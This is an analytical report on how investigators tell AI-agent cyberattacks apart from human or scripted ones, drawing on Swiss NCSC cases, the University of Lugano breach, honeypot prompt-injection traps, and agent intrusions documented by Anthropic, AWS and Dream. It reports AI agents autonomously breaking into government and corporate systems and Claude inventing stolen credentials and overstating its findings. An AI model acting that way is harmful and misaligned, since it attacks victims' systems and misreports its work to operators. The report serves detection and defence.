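The NCSC has not published which of these traces, if any, it relied on. It may have had a label from a log, an address that matched a scan, files from an attacker's server, or a security firm's conclusion based on any of these. Naming a type of tool suggests such evidence, but an analyst might also have inferred the type from an attacker's speed and changes of method.

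The FBI makes a similar distinction in its notice of 5 December, listing fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests as signs of AI agents in general, and the word "artex" in labels as a sign of ARTEX in particular. By this standard, an analyst who had seen only the general signs could report a framework but could not name the product. The NCSC reported a framework in the Swiss cases without naming the product. It may have seen only the general signs, or it may have known the product and preferred not to name it.

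The indicators that the NCSC shares with operators are also inconclusive, because the notice does not say that any of them came from the Swiss cases. They could have come from earlier releases, since Team Cymru had published the addresses of CyberStrikeAI servers months before and the FBI had released indicators for ARTEX on 13 November.

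## Speed, simultaneous access and changes of method as signs of an agent

When an attacker leaves no recognisable label or server address, investigators have to judge from its behaviour whether it is an agent. The NCSC associates agents with speed, trying weak passwords and known flaws, and changing method when a defence stops them. Each of these behaviours is evidence of an agent only if other attackers show it less often.

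| Behaviour in the records | Person working by hand | Fixed script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions a second or two apart for minutes on end | Very rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Work on many systems or accounts at once | Only as a team | Yes | Yes |
| Default passwords and known flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another known method after a failure | Yes, usually after a pause | Only if the programmer provided for it | Yes, often within seconds |
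| A new step that uses an unexpected detail in the response | Yes, after reading it | Hardly ever | Yes, often within seconds |

Default passwords and known flaws barely help tell attackers apart, because all three kinds of attacker rely on them. Britain's cyber agency wrote in its warning that none of the weaknesses agents were exploiting were new. It added that the agents' tools did not let attackers do anything they couldn't otherwise do, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

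Real attacks also mix behavior from the three columns. A person or an agent may start a password-guessing program, and while it runs, the records look like the work of a script in both cases. Investigators therefore learn more from the moments when somebody or something had to decide what to do next.

### How much speed reveals

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published some of the most detailed figures on speed. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes intrusions in which AI agents used standard tools but left distinct traces. The team tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026, according to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026). The attackers planted a web shell, a small program that accepts commands through a web page, then handed the attack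 to an agent.

The handover let the team compare a person with an agent. Lahousse (2026) reports in *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* that, in some of the attacks, the median gap between commands fell from 23.9 seconds under a human attacker to 1.4 seconds once the agent took over. The agent was about 17 times as fast, which explains the headline of The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals*.

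An investigator who saw such a change of rhythm during an intrusion could be fairly sure that a person had stopped typing, but that person might only have started a script. The published comparison covers agents and people, so it doesn't help with the harder task of distinguishing agents from ordinary automation. Unit 42 had other evidence for that. Faisal reports that the agents left section headers and notes on their reasoning in the scripts they wrote. Human programmers also comment their code, but few would explain their reasoning in a script they meant to run once on someone else's server.

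Average speed can also mislead. In one attack the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 active minutes over two days. That is roughly one every ten seconds, much slower than one every 1.4 seconds, perhaps because some commands took a long time to finish or because the total leaves out repeated commands. Investigators should therefore look at the gaps between individual commands rather than the average.

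The highest speeds may come from the parts of an attack in which the model decides least. According to Lahousse, Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed logins in a campaign by a group it calls Storm-0940, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. An agent that chose each attempt separately, at one every 1.4 seconds, would manage about 43 a minute, so reaching the peak this way would have taken dozens of agents working in parallel. A conventional password-guessing program could easily have reached it, whether a person or an agent started the program.

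The total time to break in is even weaker evidence of an agent. In a laboratory test by the Dutch cybersecurity centre, the AI tool ARTEX took over an outdated server running GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, in 35 minutes, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). This is quick for an attacker who still has to find the flaw, but someone who already had working code to exploit it could be quicker by hand, and a script might need only seconds.

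### Many systems at once

A single person cannot type commands on five servers in the same second, so simultaneous access suggests automation or a team. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the British agency described automated attempts to find and exploit weaknesses across organisations' internet-facing services "in quick succession". Ordinary scanners have also worked this way for decades, sending requests to many systems in parallel to save time.

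Parallel sessions are more informative when they do different work and share what they find. Suppose one session reads a password in a configuration file on a web server, and two seconds later another session, from a different address, uses it to log in to a database. Several agents under one framework could do this easily. People would normally need longer to pass the password on, and a script would do it only if its programmer had written code to recognise passwords in that kind of file and try them elsewhere.

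Simultaneous logins can also have innocent causes, such as several employees sharing an account, or one employee using a laptop and a phone while an automatic backup runs. An investigator would want to know what each session did before treating the overlap as a sign of an attacker, let alone an AI agent.

### Bursts of requests and high error rates

AIAIAI.FYI's *Swiss cyber agency confirms AI agents breached systems* (2026), a summary of The Hacker News's report on the Swiss cases, recommends correlating logs to find bursts of requests and high error rates. It also recommends installing updates within 24 hours and requiring multi-factor authentication or passkeys. These last two recommendations appear in the Swiss notice, so readers could easily assume that the log advice does too.

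The NCSC advises organisations to detect deviations from established behaviour, but its notice doesn't mention bursts or error rates. AIAIAI.FYI names no issuer for the advice about these signs and elsewhere refers to "agencies" in the plural. According to Lahousse, the British, German and Italian authorities also warned of such attacks that week, and the British agency's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* is specifically about defending against them. The advice may have come from one of these authorities or from somewhere else, but there are no grounds for attributing it to the NCSC.

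The advice is sensible, whoever gave it, because most visitors follow links that work, while attackers guess at pages, passwords and settings, so the server refuses many of their requests. The British agency considers current frameworks noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future ones might be stealthier, according to Martin. Conventional scanners are noisy too, so noise alone does not indicate an agent.

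Correlating the logs can also reveal an attacker's route through the network. A mail server, a customer portal and a remote-access system may each record only a few errors, which nobody would investigate separately, but putting them in time order may show that they all came from one attacker. An analyst can then examine what the attacker did after each error, which is much better evidence of an agent than the number of errors.

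### Changing method after a failure

A script can also appear to switch methods when a defence stops it. If its list contains a password attack followed by exploits for two known flaws, the log will show three methods in a row, each starting just after the last one failed. But the script would have tried them in the same order regardless of how the server responded.

To show that an attacker adapted, an investigator has to show that its next step depended on the target's response. For example, an attacker tries to upload a malicious program to a job application site, which refuses it with a message that only PDF files smaller than two megabytes are accepted. Three seconds later, the attacker tries again with the same program, now disguised as a PDF and just under the size limit. A script could do this only if its programmer had expected such a message. A person could do it too, but would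 probably need more than three seconds to read the message and rebuild the file.

Identifying the agent in this example requires both speed and adaptation. The adaptation makes a fixed script unlikely, and the short delay makes a person working by hand unlikely. The FBI's general signs of AI agents include a similar combination of fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests. One such change could be a coincidence or a trick the programmer built in, but if an attacker adapts this quickly to ten different and unusual errors, a model is by far the more plausible explanation.

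Some cases are still ambiguous. A skilled person with prepared tools can respond quickly, and some conventional hacking programs adjust their requests to common errors. A person might also paste each error message into a chatbot and run whatever it suggests, in which case the log would show a model's ideas at a human pace. Agents also do not always have to adapt. If an agent gets in with the first default password it tries, investigators have no failed attempts to study.

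Defenders can also change how their systems respond to an attacker and see whether its behaviour changes. The security company Eye Security did something like this during an attack that lasted several days, according to Lahousse. A researcher found a Chinese text in ARTEX's program that makes the agent abandon a target. The company then set its customer's web firewall to return this text to ARTEX, and the attack traffic fell. An ordinary refusal had the opposite effect, because the agent treated it as a reason to continue the attack.

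The text should not have affected an unrelated scanner, so the drop in traffic is some evidence that ARTEX was involved. But this evidence comes from a single attack, and the traffic might have fallen then anyway. The method also depends on a quirk of ARTEX that an operator could remove from a fork.

### What a log has to contain

A standard web server log would not be enough to prove adaptation in the upload example. It normally records times only to the nearest second, reduces the response to a status code and a size, and leaves out the data the visitor submitted. The investigator would see two or three upload attempts, at least one of which failed, but could not tell that the attacker had changed the file in response to the error message.

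A fuller record would contain:

- The time of each request and response in fractions of a second, with the clocks of all systems in agreement.
- The content of each request, including submitted forms and files.
- The text of the response, or a copy of the system as it was, so that the investigator can repeat the request and see what the attacker saw.
- Something that connects the attacker's requests, such as a session number or an account, because the attacker may send them through hundreds of different addresses.
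- After a break-in, the commands that ran on the system and their output.

Few organisations would keep all of this routinely, because it takes up a lot of storage and the submitted data include customers' passwords and personal details. Many victims will therefore be able to show that an attacker was fast but not that the attacker adapted, which would be more informative.

### Palisade Research's honeypot

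Researchers can avoid the problem of incomplete logs by building a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers so that its owner can study them. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that the two researchers built at Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI, to find out whether AI agents were already attacking systems on the open internet.

They modified Cowrie, an existing honeypot that imitates a server with remote login, and placed it at ten addresses in various countries. To attract attackers, they gave it sensitive-looking domain names, such as one that suggested an Israeli defence agency, and got it listed on search engines popular with hackers.

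The honeypot tested its visitors in two ways. The first was prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for a language model in text it will read. The researchers put such instructions in the login banner, files and the output of common commands. For example, a visitor that requested the system's version also received a note about a secret command that required the name of the first US president. An ordinary bot would ignore the note. A language model might reply with the command and "Washington", and the honeypot would then send it a request for a poem about its original purpose, which the researchers hoped would expose its operator's instructions.

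A curious person could pass this test too, so the researchers also measured response times. In their own trials, agents running on the model GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary bots that attacked the honeypot also replied in less than 1.7 seconds. The researchers could therefore use response time to rule out people, but they needed the hidden instructions to tell agents from bots.

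In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts and eight potential AI agents. In one session, the visitor had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and followed the hidden instructions, but didn't reveal its original instructions. Another visitor also followed the hidden instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought this was probably a person.

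The count of eight could be too high or too low. It includes at least one probable human and leaves out any agent that ignored the hidden instructions. The honeypot also offered only one kind of service, and attackers seeking more valuable targets may never have visited it. The result is out of date as a measure of how common agents are, since it predates both products named in the Swiss notice. The design is still instructive because it shows what researchers needed to recognise an agent even when they controlled the server and chose the questions.

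### Experiments in 2026

Prompt injection has become less dependable since then, because developers train models to resist it. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built traps that work without prompt injection, by making an attacker do something that reveals which model it uses. The title refers to a biblical story in which people's pronunciation of a word revealed where they came from.

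One trap is a server that appears to hold passwords and keys for electrical substations. To get them, the agent has to name its model and write a short text with each request. The server also delays its reply to one request to measure how long the agent's software waits before giving up. If the agent gives a plausible model name, the researchers accept it. Otherwise they compare its writing with samples from known models, since models differ in their wording, organisation and choice of details.

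With 15 candidate models, this procedure identified the right one in 90 to 92 per cent of runs on two traps, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. When the researchers told six models to give false names, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the models.

Other tests concerned the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model by masking them. If the agent later tries to log in with the masked version, the defender learns how its harness handles passwords. Harnesses also differ in how long they let a command run and in whether they run several tools at once. Fixed rules based on such differences identified the right harness out of four in 92 per cent of runs. Because some agents use their tools one at a time, a lack of simultaneous access does not rule out an agent.

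These results concern which agent is attacking, and all the test subjects were agents. Pasquini and colleagues did not measure how often their method would mistake a person or a script for an agent. The method also needs a trap set up beforehand, and an ordinary company's web server is not one. Trace, an earlier method they discuss, is closer to a victim's situation because it uses only the commands an agent runs. It identified the right model family in 98 per cent of sessions, but was tested on only seven models and one hacking exercise.

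Agents may also learn to avoid honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test of an AI penetration tester called Rouxii, which recognised open-source honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when its instructions included specific clues and in 19 per cent without them. Honeypots may therefore mostly catch agents run by careless operators.

Two other experiments did include people and conventional bots, but they involved web browsing rather than break-ins. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that a detector with only two categories, human and bot, mistook 39.1 per cent of AI agents for humans. A more elaborate two-category detector mistook 34.5 per cent. When the researchers added a third category for agents, their detectors classified the agents without error in all 30 runs.

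In a break-in, too, an analyst who asks only whether the attacker was a person or a script may put an agent in either category, depending on whether its flexibility or its speed is more noticeable. The specific signs from the experiment carry over less well. The best two were the rate of mouse events and the share of clicks in which the pointer jumped straight to its target, but an attacker who sends requests directly to a server doesn't use a mouse pointer.

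*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) used signs that a server could record, including request timing, request headers and the way a program sets up an encrypted connection. Combined with behaviour on the page, these signs distinguished six types of web agent, human visitors and conventional crawlers with 100 per cent accuracy. After only three requests, the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was just over 60 per cent. Network signs worked better at first and behaviour added more later, so a short attack would leave an investigator with less evidence. None of the agents was trying to break in, and real attackers have more reason to disguise their traffic.

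### Combining the signs

How much a sign should change an investigator's mind depends on how much more often agents show it than other attackers do. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying it by the odds before seeing the sign gives the odds afterwards:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. An investigator examining an automated attack thinks that 10 per cent of such attacks involve an agent and the rest are scripts, so the odds of an agent are 1 to 9. The attack was very fast. Such speed appears in 90 per cent of agent attacks and 60 per cent of scripted ones, so the likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. The odds rise to 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14 per cent.

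In an example with 1,000 attacks, 100 involve agents and 900 are scripts. Ninety of the agent attacks are fast, but so are 540 of the scripts, so only one in seven fast attacks involves an agent. Although nearly every agent attack is fast, speed provides little evidence of an agent because it is common among scripts too.

The investigator then finds a tool signature that is 100 times as likely in an agent attack as in a scripted one. This raises the odds of an agent from 1.5:9 to 150:9, and the probability from about 14 per cent to about 94 per cent. Without the speed, the signature would have raised the probability from 10 per cent to about 92 per cent, so the speed made little difference once the signature was found.

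Adaptation might fall in between. If quick and specific responses to unusual errors appeared in 60 per cent of agent attacks and 3 per cent of scripted ones, the likelihood ratio would be 20. That alone would raise the probability of an agent from 10 to about 69 per cent. Nobody has published real values for Swiss break-ins, and the experiments on web browsing are too different from break-ins to provide them.

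Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent, both among agent attacks and among scripted ones. Within each group, the presence of one sign must not make the other more or less likely. Bursts of requests and high error rates would fail this condition because a password-guessing program produces both at once. An investigator who treated them as separate signs would count much of the same evidence twice.

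The probability also depends heavily on how common agents are among automated attacks. If only one automated attack in 1,000 involved an agent, the same speed and signature would raise the probability to 13 per cent. In 2024, when Palisade's honeypot was finding about one potential agent per million attempts, an investigator would have had good reason to doubt even a fairly strong sign. By November 2026, with thousands of ARTEX consoles online, the same sign in a victim's log deserved more weight.

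## What the University of Lugano's records showed

The Università della Svizzera italiana (USI), the university in Lugano, is the only named Swiss victim to have blamed AI agents for a break-in in November 2026. Its operating director, Alan Valnegri, told journalists some of what was in its logs. Those details make it very likely that a program copied the university's data, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI model directed the attack.

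### The breach and its discovery

USI disclosed the breach on 19 November. According to its notice, which Corriere del Ticino's *L'USI vittima di un «incidente informatico»* (2026) quotes, outsiders had exploited a flaw in the online form software it used for surveys, scholarship requests and some kinds of job application. The server held people's answers and the documents they had attached. USI said it had secured the server, informed the authorities and was working with outside specialists to find out what had happened. Its description of the breach did not mention AI.

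According to the notice, the unauthorised access took place between 9 and 17 November. *L'attacco hacker all'USI?* (2026), an interview with Valnegri that Corriere del Ticino published on 20 November, instead refers to thefts on 9 and 17 November. The newspaper may have misread the notice, or Valnegri may have given it more precise dates. laRegione's *USI vittima di un attacco informatico* (2026) reported that when the university disclosed the breach, it was still unclear when the intrusion had begun or how long it had lasted.

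If there were two separate thefts, an agent might have carried out one and a person the other, since anyone who knew of the flaw could have used it while it was open. Valnegri didn't specify in his published remarks which day's log entries he was describing.

Valnegri told Corriere del Ticino that the university noticed the attack because it had left traces in the form system and disrupted a service. The university probably noticed around 17 November, because USI says it stopped the incident immediately. If there was also a theft on 9 November, it went unnoticed for about eight days.

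The university warned about 8,000 users that their data might have been compromised. Netzwoche, citing SRF, later reported that the attackers had stolen the data of about 8,000 users. The investigation could have confirmed the thefts by then, or journalists could have reported the number of people warned as the number of victims.

Valnegri considered identity theft the main danger. Someone with a stolen job application could pose as the applicant when dealing with a bank, an insurer or a public authority. The university advised people to be suspicious of requests for documents, bank details or payments, and to check them through its official channels.

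### How firmly Valnegri blamed AI

On 20 November Valnegri said without qualification that the breach was "a new-generation attack, the work of AI agents". He said such agents constantly watch the network for vulnerabilities and had found one in the university's software. He added that past attackers had been people with malicious intentions towards an institution.

This explanation also fits older tools. Conventional scanners search the internet around the clock for known flaws, regardless of who owns the servers, so the lack of an obvious motive isn't evidence of AI. Valnegri said the university had never been hit before, so it had little experience to draw on. He may have had better evidence than he gave the newspaper, but the forensic analysis was still under way.

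The log evidence comes from SRF's later interview with him. In Netzwoche's summary of 2 December, an automated agent had "apparently" (*offenbar*) searched the network and exploited the flaw. ICTjournal's *Cyberattaques par agents IA* (2026) puts the same claim in the conditional, which French-language journalists often use for information they have not confirmed. ICTjournal adapted its article from a text by the journalist who wrote Netzwoche's, so the two are not independent.

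Valnegri may have become less certain after two weeks of investigation, but both hedges are in the outlets' paraphrases, so the caution could equally be the journalists'. Both outlets also write "automated agent" where Valnegri had earlier said "AI agents". The two terms probably mean the same thing, since the articles are about attacks with AI agents, but "automated agent" could also describe a conventional bot.

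It is also unclear which network Valnegri meant, but he probably meant that the agent had found the flaw by searching the internet. The Italian term he used on 20 November, *la rete*, often means the internet, and USI's notice mentions access to only one application. Netzwoche's summary used the German *das Netzwerk*, which could easily suggest that an agent had explored the university's internal network. That would be a more elaborate attack, with more decisions for investigators to study.

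### Simultaneous access to every file

Netzwoche reports that the university's logs pointed to an automated attack because the attacker had accessed all the files at the same time. ICTjournal adds that the access was very fast. Both details are good evidence of automation, because a person opening each application in a browser and saving its attachments would have needed days to get through the files of thousands of users, and the log would show one file after another, with pauses.

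But a simple download script would leave the same trace. Suppose the server held 24,000 files and each took a tenth of a second to download. A script that fetched them one by one would finish in 40 minutes. With 40 connections open, it would finish in one minute, and a log that records times to the nearest second would show about 400 downloads with the same timestamp. A programmer could write such a script in a few lines, and free programs for bulk downloads exist.

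The attacker may not have needed a script. If the flaw allowed commands to run on the server, a single command could have packed the whole folder into one archive. The server would have read every file in quick succession to do this, so file access records could show them all opened at almost the same time.

An AI agent would probably have copied the files in one of these ways too. Asking a model to decide on each of thousands of downloads would be slow and expensive, and every decision would be the same. The agent would more likely write a short script or run an existing program, and the log would record that program's activity. Simultaneous access is therefore about as likely with an agent as with a person who runs a script, so it should hardly change an investigator's estimate of which was responsible.

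The copying also required the fewest decisions of any part of the attack. Before that, the attacker had to find the form software, discover that it had a flaw, exploit it and locate the stored answers. Log entries from those steps could show whether the attacker adapted to unexpected errors. Neither Netzwoche nor ICTjournal reports any such entries from Lugano.

### The altered forms

The other evidence Valnegri gave SRF may be more informative. According to ICTjournal, the attacker also altered forms and left traces that suggested an automated agent. These are probably the traces that first alerted the university, since Valnegri had said on 20 November that the attacker left those in the form system.

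Altering forms is odd for a data thief, who would normally want the theft to go unnoticed. An agent trying one technique after another without regard for secrecy might do it, but so might a conventional scanner, which can damage a form by entering test data in every field. A person could also break a form by accident, or change it deliberately to find out whether the flaw allowed editing as well as reading.

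The changes themselves could help decide between these explanations. An identical change to fifty forms within a few seconds would strongly suggest a script. An agent would be more likely if the attacker added a field to one form, got an error because the field type was invalid, and corrected that mistake three seconds later. A new form with "pentest" or "artex" in its name would suggest an attack framework. Valnegri's published remarks don't describe the changes in enough detail to tell.

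USI may be better able than most victims to investigate this, because form software stores submitted data, which ordinary server logs omit. If the attacker tested the system by filling in forms, some of those entries may have survived, along with their timestamps. The software may also keep earlier versions of each form, which would show what the attacker changed and in what order.

### The link to the NCSC's count

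The NCSC does not name victims and has not publicly confirmed that USI is one of its cases. The successful attacks it has counted include one on an "educational institution". Netzwoche and ICTjournal link that category to USI based on the university's disclosure.

The link is plausible. Both the university and the office describe a successful attack that involved AI agents. USI had informed the authorities by 19 November, although it didn't specify which ones in its notice. Five days later, the office announced that it had received its first such reports "in recent days". By 7 December, when Inside IT published an updated count, the office had still mentioned only one educational institution.

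Like the University of Lugano, schools in the canton of Vaud lost data that autumn. Between 23 and 26 October, someone took data on about 38,000 students and 3,500 teachers from a support platform for the canton's upper secondary and vocational schools, according to Ticinonews' *Ciberattacco nei licei in Vaud, in manette un 16enne* (2026). That theft fits the NCSC's category less well, because it happened about a month before the NCSC announced its first reports and Ticinonews does not mention AI agents.

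Even if USI is the institution in the NCSC's count, the count may not independently support Valnegri's claim. The NCSC's analysts may have examined the university's logs and reached the same conclusion themselves, or they may have accepted what USI or its outside specialists reported. In the second case, the university's statement and the NCSC's count would rest on the same judgement.

### The forensic analysis

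Valnegri told Corriere del Ticino that the attackers would probably never be named. He expected the trail to end at servers in places that he said guarantee anonymity, including the Netherlands.

That would prevent attribution, but the university could still establish whether an agent took part. Analysts could compare the addresses in USI's logs with scan data on ARTEX consoles, but this would not work if the traffic came through proxies. If there were thefts on both 9 and 17 November, analysts would need to check each date separately, because many consoles are short-lived.

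Files left on the university's server could provide stronger evidence. A script containing notes on its author's reasoning, like those Unit 42 found, would be much harder to attribute to a person or an ordinary bot. But an attacker who ran everything from another computer might have left no such file.

News coverage up to 7 December reported no result from the forensic analysis. The public evidence of AI involvement was still Valnegri's account of the rapid file access and the altered forms. He had not publicly named a framework or mentioned a recognisable tool signature.

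Investigators in Vaud may have had access to better evidence. According to Ticinonews, police arrested a 16-year-old student at one of the affected schools and seized his computer equipment. If the person behind that theft used an AI agent, their computer equipment could contain the agent's instructions.

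## How AI involvement was established in attacks elsewhere

In the best-documented cases outside Switzerland, investigators had records from the attacker's side, such as the instructions sent to a model or the files the attacker kept, so they did not have to rely on victims' logs alone. The NCSC may have had such records for some Swiss cases, but a victim or a national office usually depends on someone else to find them and pass them on.

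### Records from the model's provider

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which attackers used the company's AI model, Claude, to carry out break-ins. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not explain how it reached that conclusion.

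As the provider, Anthropic had records of how the attackers used Claude. Any single request would have revealed little, because the attackers' framework divided the work into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and the operators claimed to work for security companies that were testing defences. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

At the campaign's peak, Claude received thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several per second. Anthropic already knew that a model was handling the requests, and only needed to find out whether a person was reading each answer before asking for the next step. Nobody can do that several times a second, so speed was much better evidence for Anthropic than it would have been for a victim, who would also have had to rule out an ordinary script.

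People still made the main decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen logins to reach further systems, and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

Anthropic inferred that share from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, and doesn't explain how it measured work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If the operator's shortest times match Claude's shortest and the longest match the longest, the operator accounted for only about 3 to 5 per cent of the total time. The estimate of 10 to 20 per cent must therefore include other human work or use a different measure.

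Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only what happened through Claude. If the attackers did some of the work by hand or with another company's model, that work would be missing from Anthropic's records, and Claude's share would be lower than it appeared in them. The records may have been incomplete, because evidence suggested that the attackers later handed their access to other teams.

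Claude also made mistakes that complicate the use of its output as evidence. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it claimed to have obtained logins that did not work, and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. A record in which Claude reports stealing a password therefore proves that Claude was involved, but an investigator would have to check with the victim to confirm the theft.

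Outsiders could check little for themselves, because the report names no victims and contains no network addresses, file hashes or other technical indicators. Security researchers criticised Anthropic for omitting the indicators, without which other organisations could not search their logs for the same attackers. In the report, Anthropic gives no reason for leaving them out, but says it shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations.

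The attackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools that legitimate testers also use, so publishing indicators might have helped little. That is a good argument against publishing the names of the tools, but a weaker one against publishing the addresses of the attackers' servers.

Provider records could help a Swiss victim only if the provider noticed the attack and contacted the victim or the authorities, or if investigators knew which provider to ask. The NCSC has not said publicly whether a model provider helped it with any of the November cases.

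### Files on an attacker's server

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Firewalls control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker got in through weak passwords on devices whose management pages were open to the internet, without exploiting any flaw in the FortiGate software.

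Amazon's threat researchers found a server that hosted the attacker's tools. The attacker had also left unencrypted, publicly accessible files on it, including AI-generated attack plans, configurations stolen from victims and the source code of custom programs. The researchers could see from these files how the attacker had prepared the operation, which few victims could have worked out from their own logs.

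Some of the evidence of AI use was nearly direct. AWS reports that the attacker used at least two commercial AI services, which it does not name. The attacker once gave a service the complete internal layout of a victim's network, along with working logins, and asked for a plan to reach more systems.

The evidence from the code required more interpretation. AWS attributed the programs to AI partly because their comments only repeated function names and because more effort had gone into formatting than into making the programs work reliably. An inexperienced human programmer could produce code with the same faults. These faults are more convincing evidence of AI use alongside the attack plans than they would be in a single script found on a victim's computer.

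AWS also compared the attacker's output with the attacker's ability. The researchers concluded that one person or a very small group had used AI to make all the programs, whose number and variety would normally suggest a well-resourced team. They rated the attacker's technical skill as low to medium. The attacker's notes recorded repeated failures against systems that were up to date or closed off, and the attacker generally moved on to easier targets.

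By this assessment, the case was rather different from the attacks the NCSC described. According to AWS, the AI services produced accurate commands, but the attacker struggled when conditions differed from the plan. An agent would have read the error message and tried something else. The files are therefore strong evidence that a person relied heavily on AI, but weaker evidence that an agent chose the steps during the break-ins.

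Outsiders could investigate that question because AWS published two of the attacker's network addresses. At one of them, Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI, an agent framework that AWS does not mention in its account. The attacker probably had this framework as well as chatbots.

Technical indicators can also connect investigations that began separately. The security company Trend Micro was tracking a group that, according to leaked conversations, broke into six Mexican government bodies with the help of an AI agent between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. A news report described what looked like the same attacks. Trend Micro confirmed that it was the same group after a later, more detailed report included technical indicators.

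AWS nevertheless warned against relying too heavily on indicators in its own case. The attacker used ordinary open-source security programs, and finding these on a network does not prove a break-in. AWS recommended looking instead for abnormal behaviour, such as unusual remote logins. The NCSC's advice on detection is similar.

An exposed server can provide stronger evidence of an agent than Amazon's researchers had. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a server that the security company CloudSEK found. It belonged to a hacking group known as Silent Lynx and held more than a dozen gigabytes of data, including stolen government documents and records of an operator directing Hermes, an open-source AI agent, and of the work the agent did. The operator wrote to Hermes in Russian and could send it instructions from a phone.

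Evidence from exposed servers may understate the skill of attackers who use AI, because the most competent are less likely to leave their files unprotected.

### A team of agents in Taiwan

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described an attack on a government in the Asia-Pacific region, carried out in 12 waves over about four days in early July. Up to eight AI agents had worked at once, each on its own target or technique. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

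Netzwoche's *Hacker greifen Regierung mit Team von KI-Agenten an* (2026) reports that Dream discovered traces of the operation in an archive online. This was the attackers' working archive, which contained 160 megabytes of data in roughly 1,400 files. As in Amazon's investigation, the central evidence was the attacker's files rather than the victims' logs.

The archive showed that the agents ran on two open-source platforms, Hermes and OpenClaw, and it also contained reasons for what they did. The system estimated the chance that different routes would succeed and changed its plans as results came in. It gave one route a 99 per cent chance, and 84 of the 85 accounts it tried then worked. It also discarded seven false alarms, including a suspected database flaw that turned out to be a slow response from a mail server, according to SecureWorld.

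Dream could read these decisions in the system's logs, which makes its evidence of adaptation much stronger than the evidence from Lugano. Netzwoche reports that Dream still could not determine which language model drove the agents. A model provider would have known immediately which model it was if the attackers had used its service.

The archive's main weakness is that the agents appear to have produced many of the records themselves. An agent may record a success that never happened, as Claude's false claims in the earlier campaign show. SecureWorld reports that findings had to pass six rounds of verification before the system accepted them as confirmed, but those checks were also part of the attackers' system. Comparing the archive with the victims' records would be a better test of the figures.

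Taiwan's government provided some outside confirmation. Dream had not named the country, but the *Financial Times* identified it through a person familiar with the attack. The Ministry of Digital Affairs then said it had detected AI-assisted attacks on government agencies in July and that the agencies had dealt with them (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). The ministry said its own monitoring units had noticed the activity, and it had issued advisories from 20 July, more than three weeks before Dream's account became public.

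The ministry also named OpenClaw as one of the tools, a fairly specific match with Dream's account. But the two findings may not be completely independent. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Dream notified the affected government entities through national computer emergency response channels. If it did so before the ministry finished its investigation, the ministry could have learned about OpenClaw from Dream.

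Dream and the ministry also differed on how much the agents had done alone. Dream's strategy chief, Amir Becker, told the *Financial Times* that he had never seen such an "end-to-end autonomous" attack on a government target, according to Netzwoche. According to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), the ministry described a hybrid approach in which hackers combined conventional operations with AI agents. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) quotes the ministry's statement but opens by reporting that experts believe this was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies.

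Both accounts could be partly right, because they probably relied on different evidence. Dream had the agents' files, which might contain little about what people did by hand. The ministry could examine the affected systems and might have found activity missing from those files. "Hybrid" therefore seems the safer description of the whole attack, even if the agents worked with very little human direction in the part Dream could see.

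Dream also had a commercial reason to emphasise autonomy, because governments that fear autonomous attackers are likely customers. Dream's *Sovereign AI and National Cyber-Defense Platform for Nation States* advertises one product that protects governments and critical infrastructure, and another that autonomously finds and fixes vulnerabilities. This is a reason to treat the company's broader descriptions with more caution than the contents of the archive's files, but not to dismiss the archive, particularly since Taiwan confirmed that AI agents were involved. Anthropic had a similar interest, since it used its report to recommend AI for cyber defence.

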